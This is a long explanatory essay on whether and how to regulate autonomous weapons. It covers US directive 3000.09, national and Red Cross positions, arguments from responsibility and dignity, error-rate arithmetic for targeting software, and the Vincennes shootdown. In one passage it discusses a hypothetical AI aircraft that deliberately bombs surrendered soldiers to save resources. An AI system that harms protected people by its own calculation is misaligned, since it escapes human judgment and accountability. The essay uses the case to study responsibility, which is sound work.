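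Arkin largely agreed that evidence was missing. By 2013 he supported a moratorium on using such weapons until they could behave at least as well as soldiers, but he still opposed a permanent ban. Ford likewise said that tests could determine whether a machine's decisions were correct.

### The law already applies

Opponents of a treaty argue that governments do not need new law to control these weapons. The rules on distinction and proportionality apply whatever weapon an army uses, and Ford maintained that people and states remain responsible for their decisions. Before the United States fields a weapon, government lawyers review whether troops can use it lawfully, given where, how and under what orders they will use it. A weapon that fails this review must be redesigned or stay out of service.

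The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt made the argument more exact in 2013 by separating unlawful weapons from unlawful uses. A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for instance, nobody could direct it at a military target anywhere. An autonomous submarine hunter passes that test because it can be directed at military targets in the open ocean. Sending a machine that cannot recognise civilians into a city would be an unlawful use, as is firing an ordinary rocket blindly into one, but governments have not banned all rockets.

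Ford also questioned whether control at the moment of firing matters as much as campaigners think. For example, a fighter pilot may never see the enemy aircraft. Software combines radar, infrared and other signals and warns that someone is about to shoot, and the pilot fires without being able to check the warning. Ford thought people accept this partly because human judgment went into designing the sensors and software. He concluded that judgment during a weapon's development and deployment may do more to keep its use lawful than control at any given moment.

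The example could equally support giving pilots better displays and more time, since it shows that human approval may be a weak safeguard. But it does count against the view that having a human pull the trigger is enough.

Legal reviews are a weaker safeguard than they sound because the government that wants the weapon conducts the review and usually keeps the result secret. Few countries have shown that they do such reviews regularly, and Ford said China and Russia in particular needed to improve theirs. He doubted that anyone could define or enforce a ban, but his remedy relies on the same governments to examine their weapons honestly without anyone checking.

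### If a rival goes first

Robert Work, deputy defence secretary under President Obama, worried that adversaries would field fully autonomous weapons. He said the United States might then have to "delegate authority to machines" because "humans simply cannot operate at the same speed", IEEE Spectrum reported. According to Klare, the Congressional Research Service said in 2018 that the US armed forces might well feel compelled to field such weapons too if enemy systems made it impractical to keep a person in the loop.

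The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) makes the same argument for moving quickly. It accuses competitors of using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", though it gives no examples. It also promises Americans a lasting advantage in AI, as well as operations precise enough to limit civilian harm.

Russian officials have reasoned similarly. In 2013 Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin urged Russian industry to build weapons that "strike on their own" and pointed to American developments.

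If a rival really gains a large advantage from autonomous weapons and nobody can verify its promises, a country that abstains alone makes itself less safe. This argument is a weaker guide to which weapons the country should copy. A rival's faster ship defences, for instance, don't justify building robots that hunt infantry.

### Directive 3000.09

In the summer of 2012, the Pentagon's science advisers urged it to use autonomy "more aggressively", according to FAS's *Weapons Autonomy*. That November, Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the main US policy directive on autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026). His successors revised it in January 2023.

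The 2023 version of the U.S. Department of Defense directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Developers must test a weapon realistically, against enemies who adapt. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request an operator's input. It must also have controls that operators can understand and a clear way to switch functions off.

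Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds of weapon are exempt.

| Weapon and use | Senior approval |
|---|---|
| Missile that homes on a tank an operator selected | Not required |
| Supervised gun that protects a crewed ship from a missile attack | Not required |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed vessel from drones | Not required |
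| Non-lethal jammer that disables equipment by itself | Not required |
| Munition that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | Required |
| Gun that selects and shoots people by itself | Required |
| Mine or cyber weapon | Directive does not apply |

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. The directive does not forbid weapons that select people as targets, and it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as avoiding all risk by never attacking.

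For this reason Gubrud called the 2012 version a policy that "pretends to be cautious and responsible" while clearing the way for early use. Many accounts had wrongly claimed that it required a person in the loop. He especially criticized the semi-autonomous category. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile would search a wide area of sea and use its own computers to tell enemy warships from civilian vessels, yet it needed no senior certification because an operator had nominally selected the target.

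The 2023 version of the directive narrows this gap, because naming a model of tank or aircraft does not count as selecting a target. But naming a particular flotilla does, so a missile sent against one can still count as semi-autonomous even if its software decides which ship to hit. Gubrud was right that the directive permits more than its reputation suggests, but he went too far in doubting that it restricted anything, since two rounds of testing and approval can delay or stop a programme.

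The revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions helped developers navigate the process without imposing major new limits. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, also thought the new version seemed designed to bring autonomous weapons into service.

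Policy changed faster in 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in January Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon retaliated. In a memorandum on 5 June, President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

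A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite, especially one that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argued that the rewrite should cover more, counting the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to have become public by early December.

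The Senate Armed Services Committee had meanwhile approved a bill that would put the review process into law and require ways to intervene in or end an attack, as well as records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also bar AI from the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In the same bill, the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version was shorter and left more to the Pentagon.

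The armed forces are reorganising without waiting for the new text. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it should begin operating by October 2027. Its approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly, "while winning the cost exchange".

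### Russia, Israel and India

Like the United States, these three countries have argued that existing law is an adequate basis for controlling autonomous weapons. They set out their positions in replies that the UN secretary-general published in 2024.

Russia saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions. It accepted that people should control such weapons, but held that the control need not be direct and that each state should choose its form. In papers for the Geneva talks, Russia also argued that automation can reduce harm caused by an operator's mistakes, mental state, or moral and religious views. Arkin made a similar argument, but he wanted to remove anger and fear. Moral views are different because they sometimes lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order.

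Israel also opposed a new binding treaty. It said that autonomous features could make attacks more precise and spare civilians, and that people would apply their judgment throughout a weapon's life, from design to use. On this view, much as under the American standard, human judgment does not require someone to approve each attack.

India called a binding treaty premature while governments still disagreed about what they would be regulating. It wanted the discussion to stay within the CCW, where the main military powers take part and any of them can block a decision.

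## The case for requiring human control

Governments that oppose a treaty say that people already exercise judgment over autonomous weapons when they design, approve and launch them. Critics think this is not enough, but disagree about what would be. Some hold that a person must make each decision to kill, however accurate machines become. Others would let a machine choose among targets as long as people keep its choices within tight limits. Both groups call their demand "human control", so the two are easily confused.

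Much of the case for the strict view came from a small group. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, and Jürgen Altmann founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in September 2009, and Mark Gubrud was also a member. ICRAC has no connection with the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). They wanted similar rules, but their reasons are hard to reconcile.

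### Who answers for a war crime?

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the bombing would frighten other troops. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asked who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

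The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong people. If it learns from experience, it will also make choices they could not predict, and Sparrow thought blaming the programmers for these would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The commander sent the machine into battle but did not order the attack on those people, and the more freely the machine chooses, the less control the commander has.

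The remaining possibility is to hold the machine itself responsible. Sparrow argued that punishment only makes sense for something that can suffer, in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. No existing or planned weapon came close to meeting that condition. A machine that did meet it would count morally as a person, so sending it to die in a soldier's place would defeat the purpose of building it.

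Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child can decide whom to shoot, so the adult in charge does not control each killing, but the child understands too little to be blamed for it. Sparrow expected autonomous weapons to remain in this position for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow thought this gap in responsibility mattered because an army that kills people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. He held that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why they did it. He accepted that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, but he objected to weapons for which this would be the normal result.

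The obvious reply is that commanders remain responsible. An officer who fires artillery knows some shells will land in the wrong place and takes responsibility for that risk. Suppose tests show that an autonomous weapon attacks surrendering soldiers once in every 1,000 missions. An officer who orders 2,000 missions should expect about two such attacks, so he or she cannot call them unforeseeable. Phil Lemmons had taken much the same view in Byte in 1985. Sparrow agreed that the comparison with artillery worked for the weapons of 2007, but he thought it would fail for machines that really chose their own targets.

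Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) explains why existing law might not hold a commander responsible for an autonomous weapon's attack. Commanders are guilty of a subordinate's crime if they knew or should have known about it and failed to prevent or punish it. But a machine has no criminal intent, so its attack may not count as a crime. The commander also may not have understood the software well enough to foresee the attack, and cannot punish a machine. Suing for damages would be difficult too, because American law largely protects the government and the contractors that build weapons to its specifications. A compensation fund could pay the victims, but it would not establish who had wronged them.

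Governments could close some of these gaps. In his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* for the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns (2013) suggested assigning responsibility before each use, making the weapon record what it does, and reviewing the footage of every killing. Gubrud took a stricter position in the ICRAC essay on the principle of humanity. He called it "a mere pretense of responsibility" for a commander to answer in advance for attacks in circumstances that nobody can fully anticipate.

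That seems too strong. Navies hold captains accountable when their ships run aground, even if the captains were asleep, and captains take command on those terms. But losing a command is very different from being convicted of a war crime, and convicting an officer for an attack nobody could have foreseen would be the injustice Sparrow feared. The responsibility gap is therefore a good argument against weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, but a much weaker one against weapons whose rare failures are well understood.

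### Asaro's duty not to delegate

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) argued that people have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged, "in each and every case", that the attack is legal and moral. Asaro treated whether a machine could make such decisions acceptably as a separate question from whether it should make them.

Engineers tend to treat distinction as a sorting task, with civilians in one group and combatants in the other. Asaro's counterexample was a civilian who takes part in the fighting. Under Red Cross guidelines, such a person loses protection only while doing something that meets three conditions:

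- it is likely to harm a side's military operations, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects
- it would cause that harm directly
- its purpose is to support one side in the conflict against another.

A farmer with a rifle may be joining an ambush or protecting the farm from thieves. To tell which, someone has to judge the farmer's intentions and the military situation. Asaro concluded that the law requires the attacker to think about the lives at stake rather than carry out a calculation, and that only a person can do that thinking.

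He also drew on the right to a fair trial. A defendant can ask a judge whether a rule fits the case, and a program would not satisfy that right even if it made fewer errors than judges. Military officers can delegate authority, but they can pass the power to kill only to someone who can bear responsibility for using it.

The comparison with a trial is weak, since the law of war allows soldiers to kill sleeping enemy soldiers without a hearing. The drafters of the Geneva Conventions also had no reason to consider fighters who were not human, so although they assumed human judgment, they did not necessarily prohibit anything else. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who opposed a ban, found the moral principle hard to debate because a person either accepts it or does not. Asaro's answer, that the principle is already implicit in the law, is more convincing for the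 farmer with the rifle than for a column of tanks.

Asaro answered the claim that accurate machines would save lives by arguing that if a program can recognise civilians better than any soldier can, an army can use it as an adviser. Suppose it proposes 1,000 attacks, 20 of them on civilians by mistake. An officer who can only approve or reject its proposals cannot add to those 20 mistakes and may catch some of them. But the officer will also reject some sound proposals. Reviewing each proposal takes time and requires a working radio link, as does using Arkin's governor on a weapon that a person controls.

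Asaro's duty also requires more than having a person in the loop. He wrote that an untrained operator who has to confirm a stream of targets under time pressure "may be no better than an automaton", and he considered it unethical to design a system that puts someone in that position.

### Dignity, and the comparison with bombs

Christof Heyns considered the possibility that autonomous weapons would obey the law and, on average, save lives. Like Weizenbaum, he did not think that competence would settle whether machines should make these decisions. He wrote that if it is inherently wrong for a machine to decide whom to kill, no level of performance can justify it. His concern covered enemy fighters as well as civilians.

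Heyns believed that a person somewhere should have to reckon with each life lost. Letting a machine decide to kill removes the moment in which someone might hold back. Soldiers can commit atrocities, but they sometimes show more mercy than the law requires, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum never will. He wrote that descriptions of people being "exterminated" by robots brought to mind "some kind of mechanized pesticide". Yet he asked governments only to suspend work on certain aspects of the weapons while they discussed the issue.

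The dignity argument faces the problem that ordinary weapons do not show people much respect either. A shell does not deliberate, and the crew that fires it may never see the people it kills. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, set out an ethical case for allowing machines to choose targets in specific settings, but still objected that the weapons fail to express respect for the enemy. A reply with nearly the same title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), called the supposed difference between these weapons and accepted ones "illusory".

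Critics can answer the mines half of this comparison more easily, because they object to mines too. Sparrow had already argued in 2007 that anti-personnel mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for who dies, and most countries had banned them by then.

Artillery is a harder case for the argument from dignity, because a shell fired into a wood where enemy troops may be hiding is not aimed at anyone in particular. One answer is that the gunners choose a place and a time, and someone judges that an attack there and then is justified, while a munition that searches a whole district for fighters leaves the place and time open. But this is a difference of degree, since neither attack involves a decision about each person. If dignity requires such a decision, much of ordinary warfare violates it, and if a decision about a place and time is enough, an autonomous weapon with tight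 limits could satisfy it too.

The argument is stronger against software that picks out people by their characteristics. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) objects to weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to represent human beings. It warns that their makers could build in age, sex or race as signs of an enemy, or that the software could acquire such a bias unintentionally. Soldiers also use such crude signs, but they can look again and change their minds.

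### Gubrud's new principle

Gubrud thought it was a mistake to look for a ban in existing law. In the ICRAC essay he accepted several arguments against doing so. He agreed that the principle of distinction cannot require perfection from machines, since people do not achieve it, and that commanders judge what is "excessive" partly from past examples, which programmers could put in a database. He therefore rejected the kind of argument that Asaro relied on, although both wanted a ban.

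He argued instead for declaring a new principle, because the threat was new. ICRAC's founding statement had only proposed that governments discuss a prohibition. Its Berlin Statement of 2010 declared that "it is unacceptable for machines to control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in war, and that at least one person must be responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. The members presented this as their belief and did not try to prove it.

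Gubrud wanted the principle because people who do the fighting and feel its losses can decide that they have had enough. He also doubted that anyone would program a military machine to recognise when its own side was in the wrong, or when it should accept defeat. He drew the principle broadly, to cover non-lethal force and attacks on property, including other machines. It also forbids a machine to determine an attack by narrowing the options that a person sees, which could rule out some target-listing software that most definitions of autonomous weapons do not cover.

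A rule that leads to more civilian deaths needs a reason, and declaring a principle does not give one to people who disagree with it. Critics quoted in Human Rights Watch's 2016 report made this complaint about the demand that there be someone to hold accountable, but it also applies to Gubrud's principle. If autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 5 civilians in 1,000 attacks and supervised weapons would wrongly kill 8, a rule requiring supervision would lead to three more deaths.

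Gubrud could reply that the rule affects more than those 1,000 attacks. If it also prevents a war or helps to end one sooner, it may save far more than three people. This is a serious answer, but it depends on facts about arms races and escalation, and it no longer treats human control as important whatever the consequences. People who do treat it that way have to accept the three deaths, and they should say so. Their position resembles refusing to torture a prisoner even if the information might save someone. Many people accept that rule, so the strict view is not absurd.

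### What the public thinks

Gubrud expected almost everyone to be disgusted by the idea of machines deciding to kill, and he expected that disgust to drive a campaign against it, so it matters how many people share the feeling. Public opinion may also matter legally. In *Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, a statement for Human Rights Watch at the Geneva talks, Docherty (2018) relied on the Martens clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war. Where no specific rule exists, the clause protects people through the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Opponents of a ban regard it as a stopgap that rarely applies.

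In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 19,000 people online in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups seeking a treaty. Ipsos told respondents that the United Nations was reviewing weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones whose targets people choose, and asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Sixty-two percent were opposed, 21 percent were in favour, and the rest were unsure. Online samples in poorer countries tend to leave out rural or less educated people.

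The question did not mention what the weapons might achieve. In American survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for the weapons rose when people read that other countries were developing them, or that using them would protect American troops. This suggests that much of the opposition is conditional, which fits poorly with a principle meant to hold without exception. These surveys also predate the mass use of small drones in Ukraine, which may have changed opinions in either direction.

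### How much control is meaningful?

The alternative to requiring a human decision on every killing is to regulate how much control people keep. Campaigners introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" for this, and governments quickly adopted it, partly because it was vague. The ethicist Wendell Wallach noted in *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Communications of the ACM, that some people thought an order given before launch was enough, while others wanted a person to take part in selecting and killing each target.

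Wallach illustrated the difference with a four-legged robot that carries explosives to a military outpost. An officer chose the location with good reason, but the outpost becomes a makeshift hospital while the robot is walking there. A strong definition of meaningful control requires someone to inspect the site again before the explosives go off. Wallach admitted that a similar rule would cause problems for cruise missiles, whose targets can also change after launch.

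Human Rights Watch later described in more detail what the phrase should require. Operators need to understand the surroundings, know what the weapon might treat as a target, and have time to think. The weapon must be reliable and predictable, send back relevant information, and allow a person to intervene after activating it. There must also be limits on how long it operates, over what area, and against which kinds of target. None of these is sufficient by itself, since a person who can stop the weapon but doesn't know what it is about to hit has little control.

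Limits on area and time reinforce each other. If things that the weapon would mistake for a target appear at a steady rate, then

expected mistaken attacks = rate × area × time

Suppose one such vehicle appears per hour in every 100 square kilometres, and the weapon attacks every one it encounters.

| Mission | Area | Time | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short search | 10 km² | 10 minutes | 0.017, or about one in 60 missions |
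| Long search | 100 km² | 2 hours | 2 per mission |

The long search is 120 times as dangerous, though the software is the same. A commander could also cap the harm by allowing the weapon to strike only once.

### The Red Cross position

From 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments to agree on limits on autonomous weapons, but did not say whether these should be law or policy. On 12 May 2021 it called for a treaty. It recommended the two-tier approach of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and restricting the rest (ICRC, 2021). The prohibition would cover weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The rest should attack only things that are military by nature, such as warships, and only where no civilians are present. There should be limits on the area, duration and scale of their use, and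 a person should be able to supervise them and switch them off.

The ICRC treats people and objects differently partly because a person's legal status can change quickly. A soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon took off may be wounded or surrendering when it arrives, whereas a warship will usually still be a lawful target. The ICRC would also exclude as targets buildings that are only temporarily military, such as a school that troops have occupied, because the troops may leave.

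Tanks and warships also have crews who can surrender. If the distinction is about dignity, it would be odd to protect an infantryman, but not a tank driver, from being selected as a target by a machine. The distinction makes more sense as a practical compromise, and the law on mines provides a precedent. The ICRC recalls that governments restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Most then decided that restrictions were not enough for mines triggered by people and banned those in 1997, but the treaty left anti-vehicle mines legal.

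The ICRC also answered the claim that machines would obey the law better than soldiers. It argued that people launch the weapons either way, so the right comparison is between people who attack targets they have chosen and people who use a weapon that finds its own targets. This is a fairer comparison than soldier against robot. But the ICRC's further claim that autonomous weapons always make it harder to limit the effects of an attack is too sweeping. A munition that seeks out radars over an empty desert may endanger fewer civilians than a bomb dropped on a building because of a bad tip.

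Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons at a Washington think tank, told Defense One (2021) that the position combined ideas from campaigners and the US government. He expected the debate to shift to the meaning of terms such as "unpredictable". The ICRC now lists weapons that incorporate machine learning, along with some swarms, among those likely to be unpredictable. Modern target-recognition software usually depends on machine learning, so a broad reading of the term would ban many of the weapons that the treaty is supposed to regulate. A narrower reading would cover only systems that keep learning after launch, which worry the ICRC most.

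### From a total ban to two tiers

Campaigners began by calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. The British group Article 36 did so in March 2012. Its statement, reprinted in an ICRC casebook, compared armed robots to landmines because both respond with force to an incoming signal. That November Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, and Schmitt wrote his defence of the weapons to rebut it.

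In 2016 Human Rights Watch still argued that only an absolute ban would work. Its opponents had suggested allowing the weapons in deserts or under the sea, where few civilians would be at risk. The organisation replied that defenders of cluster munitions had also cited isolated targets in deserts, and that armies had then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This remains one of the best arguments against relying on restrictions, because an army that buys a weapon for one setting can use it in others.

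The emphasis had shifted by 2018, when Docherty told the Geneva talks that requiring meaningful human control was "effectively the same" as prohibiting weapons that lacked it. In 2020 Human Rights Watch outlined a treaty that would create a general duty to keep such control and ban both weapons that by their nature operate without it and weapons that use sensor data to target people. Governments would have to take steps to keep all other systems that select and engage targets under human control. When the ICRC announced a similar proposal in 2021, Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*. Diplomats in Geneva also discussed a two-tier approach in the talks that led to the experts' text of September 2026.

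Some of this was a change of wording, since Human Rights Watch had defined "fully autonomous" weapons as those without meaningful human control, and the ban it proposed never covered every machine that fires by itself. But it also made a real concession. In 2016 it had refused to let autonomous weapons operate in special conditions, and in 2020 it accepted that some weapons could choose their own targets if people controlled the conditions. That change made the proposal easier to accept for countries whose ships carry automatic guns.

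### Four weapons under three rules

The positions are easiest to tell apart when applied to particular weapons. The comparison includes the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment." Human Rights Watch prefers "meaningful" to "appropriate" because what is appropriate depends on the context, and "control" to "judgment" because control includes acting on a judgment.

| Weapon | A person makes each decision to kill | ICRC's two tiers | US "appropriate levels" |
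|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's missile-defence gun | Allowed as an exception, under supervision | Allowed with restrictions | Allowed, no senior review |
| Radar-hunting munition | Prohibited unless a person approves each attack | Allowed with restrictions | Allowed after senior review |
| Drone that homes on a target its operator chose | Allowed | Outside the rules | Allowed, no senior review |
| Swarm that seeks people | Prohibited | Prohibited | Possible after senior review |

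Everyone accepts the gun, though it fits badly with the strict view. Gubrud would keep it switched off until there was warning of an attack, and hold the supervisor accountable for failing to stop an obvious mistake. He allows this exception because the gun protects people from an immediate threat and nobody could react in time. Armies will make the same argument from necessity for other weapons.

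The two camps that want human control disagree about weapons that search for and attack radars. Whoever launches one does not know which radar it will attack, and Gubrud wrote that confining a weapon to a certain area and period would not create an exception to his principle. The ICRC thinks such limits can make the weapon acceptable. It considers a military radar a suitable target, but it would not allow the munition to operate over a town and would require a way for it to switch off or destroy itself. American policy would let a commander use the weapon near civilians if the expected harm was not excessive.

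The homing drone is acceptable under all three rules even if its target is a person, because the operator chose that person. How much control this provides depends on what the operator could see. If the drone loses its target behind a wall and locks on to somebody else, it has chosen the new target itself, so the strict view would require it to break off. Gubrud considered a related case, a missile that abandons its attack when it detects people near the target. The missile is in effect deciding whether to kill, but this feature makes it safer for civilians. Supporters of the strict view could accept it by forbidding machines to decide to attack but allowing them to call off an attack.

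Another awkward example is a group of weapons that the cluster munitions treaty exempts because they endanger civilians less than ordinary cluster bombs do. Each weapon has fewer than ten explosive parts, and each part finds and attacks a single object by itself. Gubrud could not see why a reasonable definition of autonomous weapons would exclude them.

American policy differs most from both forms of human control on swarms that seek people. Asaro would reject such a swarm because nobody has considered each life. The ICRC would reject it because it targets people, and possibly because drones that react to one another can behave in ways nobody predicted. US officials could approve it if tests and a legal review satisfied them, perhaps for a battlefield from which all civilians had fled. They would still have to explain how it would recognise a soldier trying to surrender. If the swarm sent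 an operator a picture of each person and waited for approval, even the strict view would permit it, provided the operator had enough time and information to refuse.

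## Do machines or supervised people judge targets better?

Ronald Arkin expected robots that feel no anger to misjudge targets less often than soldiers. Peter Asaro expected an officer who checks a program's proposals to catch some of its mistakes. Testing these claims requires comparing a machine that attacks without review, a machine whose targets a person must approve, and a person who works without the machine.

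Armies publish very few comparisons of how well machines and supervised people judge targets. Most of the public evidence comes from experiments with volunteers and from inquiries into disasters, and we can learn little from a disaster about how often the same system worked.

### How accurate software can list mostly the wrong people

Suppose 100 of the 10,000 people in a town are combatants, and an army uses software to find them. The software detects 95 percent of the combatants and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, so it flags 95 combatants and 198 other people.

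share of flagged people who are combatants = 95 / (95 + 198) ≈ 32%

The software has classified 98 percent of the town correctly, but two out of three people on the list are not combatants. The town has 99 other people for every combatant, so even a small error rate among them puts many of them on the list.

The people this software flags would be much more likely to be combatants where combatants are common. If 5,000 of the 10,000 people were combatants, 98 percent of those flagged would be. A test on a battlefield that civilians have left therefore cannot show that the software is safe in a town. An army also rarely knows how many combatants are present, so it cannot calculate in advance what share of the flagged people will be combatants. To estimate that share, it has to investigate a sample of them by other means.

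### Recognising targets in the field

The few published figures on field performance are older than today's software. In early 2024 Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, was right about 60 percent of the time, a rate that could fall below 30 percent in snow. A US Air Force general said in 2021 that an experimental program had seemed about 90 percent accurate at finding missiles, but was right perhaps 25 percent of the time from a different angle.

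Deception makes the problem worse. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes a test in which engineers trained a system to detect people by having US marines walk around in front of it. Eight marines then tried to approach it undetected. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The system detected none of them, though a soldier would surely have noticed the moving box.

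Current image software would probably recognise a somersaulting marine, but an enemy can learn what a new version detects and change the disguise. Decoys also fool people, and no published test appears to compare current software with soldiers against the same decoys. Hit rates from Ukraine do not provide that comparison, because most of the drones there steer towards targets that a person has chosen.

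### Why proportionality is harder to test

Testers can score software on distinction because they know which objects are military and which are civilian. For example, they can park a rocket launcher and an ice-cream van in a field and count how often the software confuses them. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for proportionality.

Testers can check one part of the judgment, the forecast of civilian deaths. If a program forecasts three civilian deaths in each of 100 strikes and the strikes kill 600 civilians instead of 300, its forecasts are bad. But testers can't tell from the death toll whether destroying an ammunition store was worth three lives. They could ask ten officers, but if six approve the strike and four refuse, a program that approves it has matched the majority and could still be wrong.

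Legally, proportionality depends on what the attacker expected before the strike, so the outcome cannot settle whether the attacker judged it well. A strike can be lawful even if it kills more people than anyone could have foreseen. The military advantage may also depend on a plan that is not in the program's data. These problems make it just as hard to show that officers judge proportionality well as to show that a machine does.

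### What a reviewer can add

A person who can only approve or reject the software's proposals cannot add wrong targets to the list, but may remove very few of the wrong ones already on it. In the invented town, suppose a careful reviewer approves 90 percent of the combatants and rejects 80 percent of the others, while a hurried reviewer approves 99 percent and rejects only 10 percent.

| Arrangement | Combatants approved | Other people approved | Share who are combatants |
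|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Software with a careful reviewer | 86 | 40 | 68% |
| Software with a hurried reviewer | 94 | 178 | 35% |

A person reviews the targets in both of the last two rows, but the hurried reviewer hardly improves on the software. Even the careful reviewer approves 40 people who are not combatants, and lets nine more combatants go than the software does. The debate about supervision is largely about whether real officers are more like the hurried reviewer or the careful one.

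### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The airport also served the Iranian air force, which had recently moved F-14 fighters there. About seven minutes after its radar detected the airliner, the Vincennes shot it down with two missiles. All 290 people aboard died, the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported.

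The Vincennes had Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system at sea, which recorded what its sensors detected. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared those recordings with the crew's accounts.

| | What the ship's system recorded | What members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only the type that civilian aircraft use | Also a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
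| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to about 13,000 feet | Descending, to about 7,800 feet |
| Speed at launch | 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Course | Inside the civilian air corridor | Moving into position to attack |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. An operator had aimed a device that reads these codes at the airfield and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. He announced an F-14, and someone labeled the airliner as one on the ship's large display. One man jumped up and said it might be a commercial flight. The captain, William Rogers, raised his hand to show he had heard.

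In the last minute, another sailor repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed this on without looking at the console in front of him, which would have shown the aircraft climbing. The large displays could not show altitude. Rogers had known of the aircraft for less than four minutes and was busy with the gunboats for most of that time. Navy medical experts thought the crew had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

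The inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. This is good evidence for Arkin's point about people under stress. There is less evidence for Mark Gubrud's view that the crew relied too much on automation, because crew members believed one another over their instruments.

Aegis would also have fired on the airliner if it had been in charge, with orders to shoot at anything unidentified that ignored warnings and came within ten miles. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official record contradicts this. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and military aircraft can also send the civilian signal.

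The captain of a less advanced ship nearby, the frigate USS Sides, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. Cox (2018) recounts in *The Fog of War*, a Navy history, that the captain, David Carlson, noticed that the aircraft was climbing, gave off no fighter's radar signals, and did not react when he aimed a missile radar at it. He did not tell the Vincennes's crew, because he trusted their Aegis system to give them a better picture than his own.

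Cox also has a different explanation for the mistake about altitude. Rogers asked about the aircraft by its original track number, 4474, but the computer had since given that number to an American jet that was descending far away. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks on the data link between the ships, and suggested that the sailor had misread the display or confused range with altitude. But its timeline gives Cox some support, because it lists 4474 as an aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots, which is close to the speed the crew remembered. If Cox is right, the crew asked a sensible question and the way the system reused track numbers misled them.

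The Navy disciplined nobody. The defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said it would change the displays and test operators psychologically.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003, killing both crew, and another shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot, according to FlightGlobal (2004).

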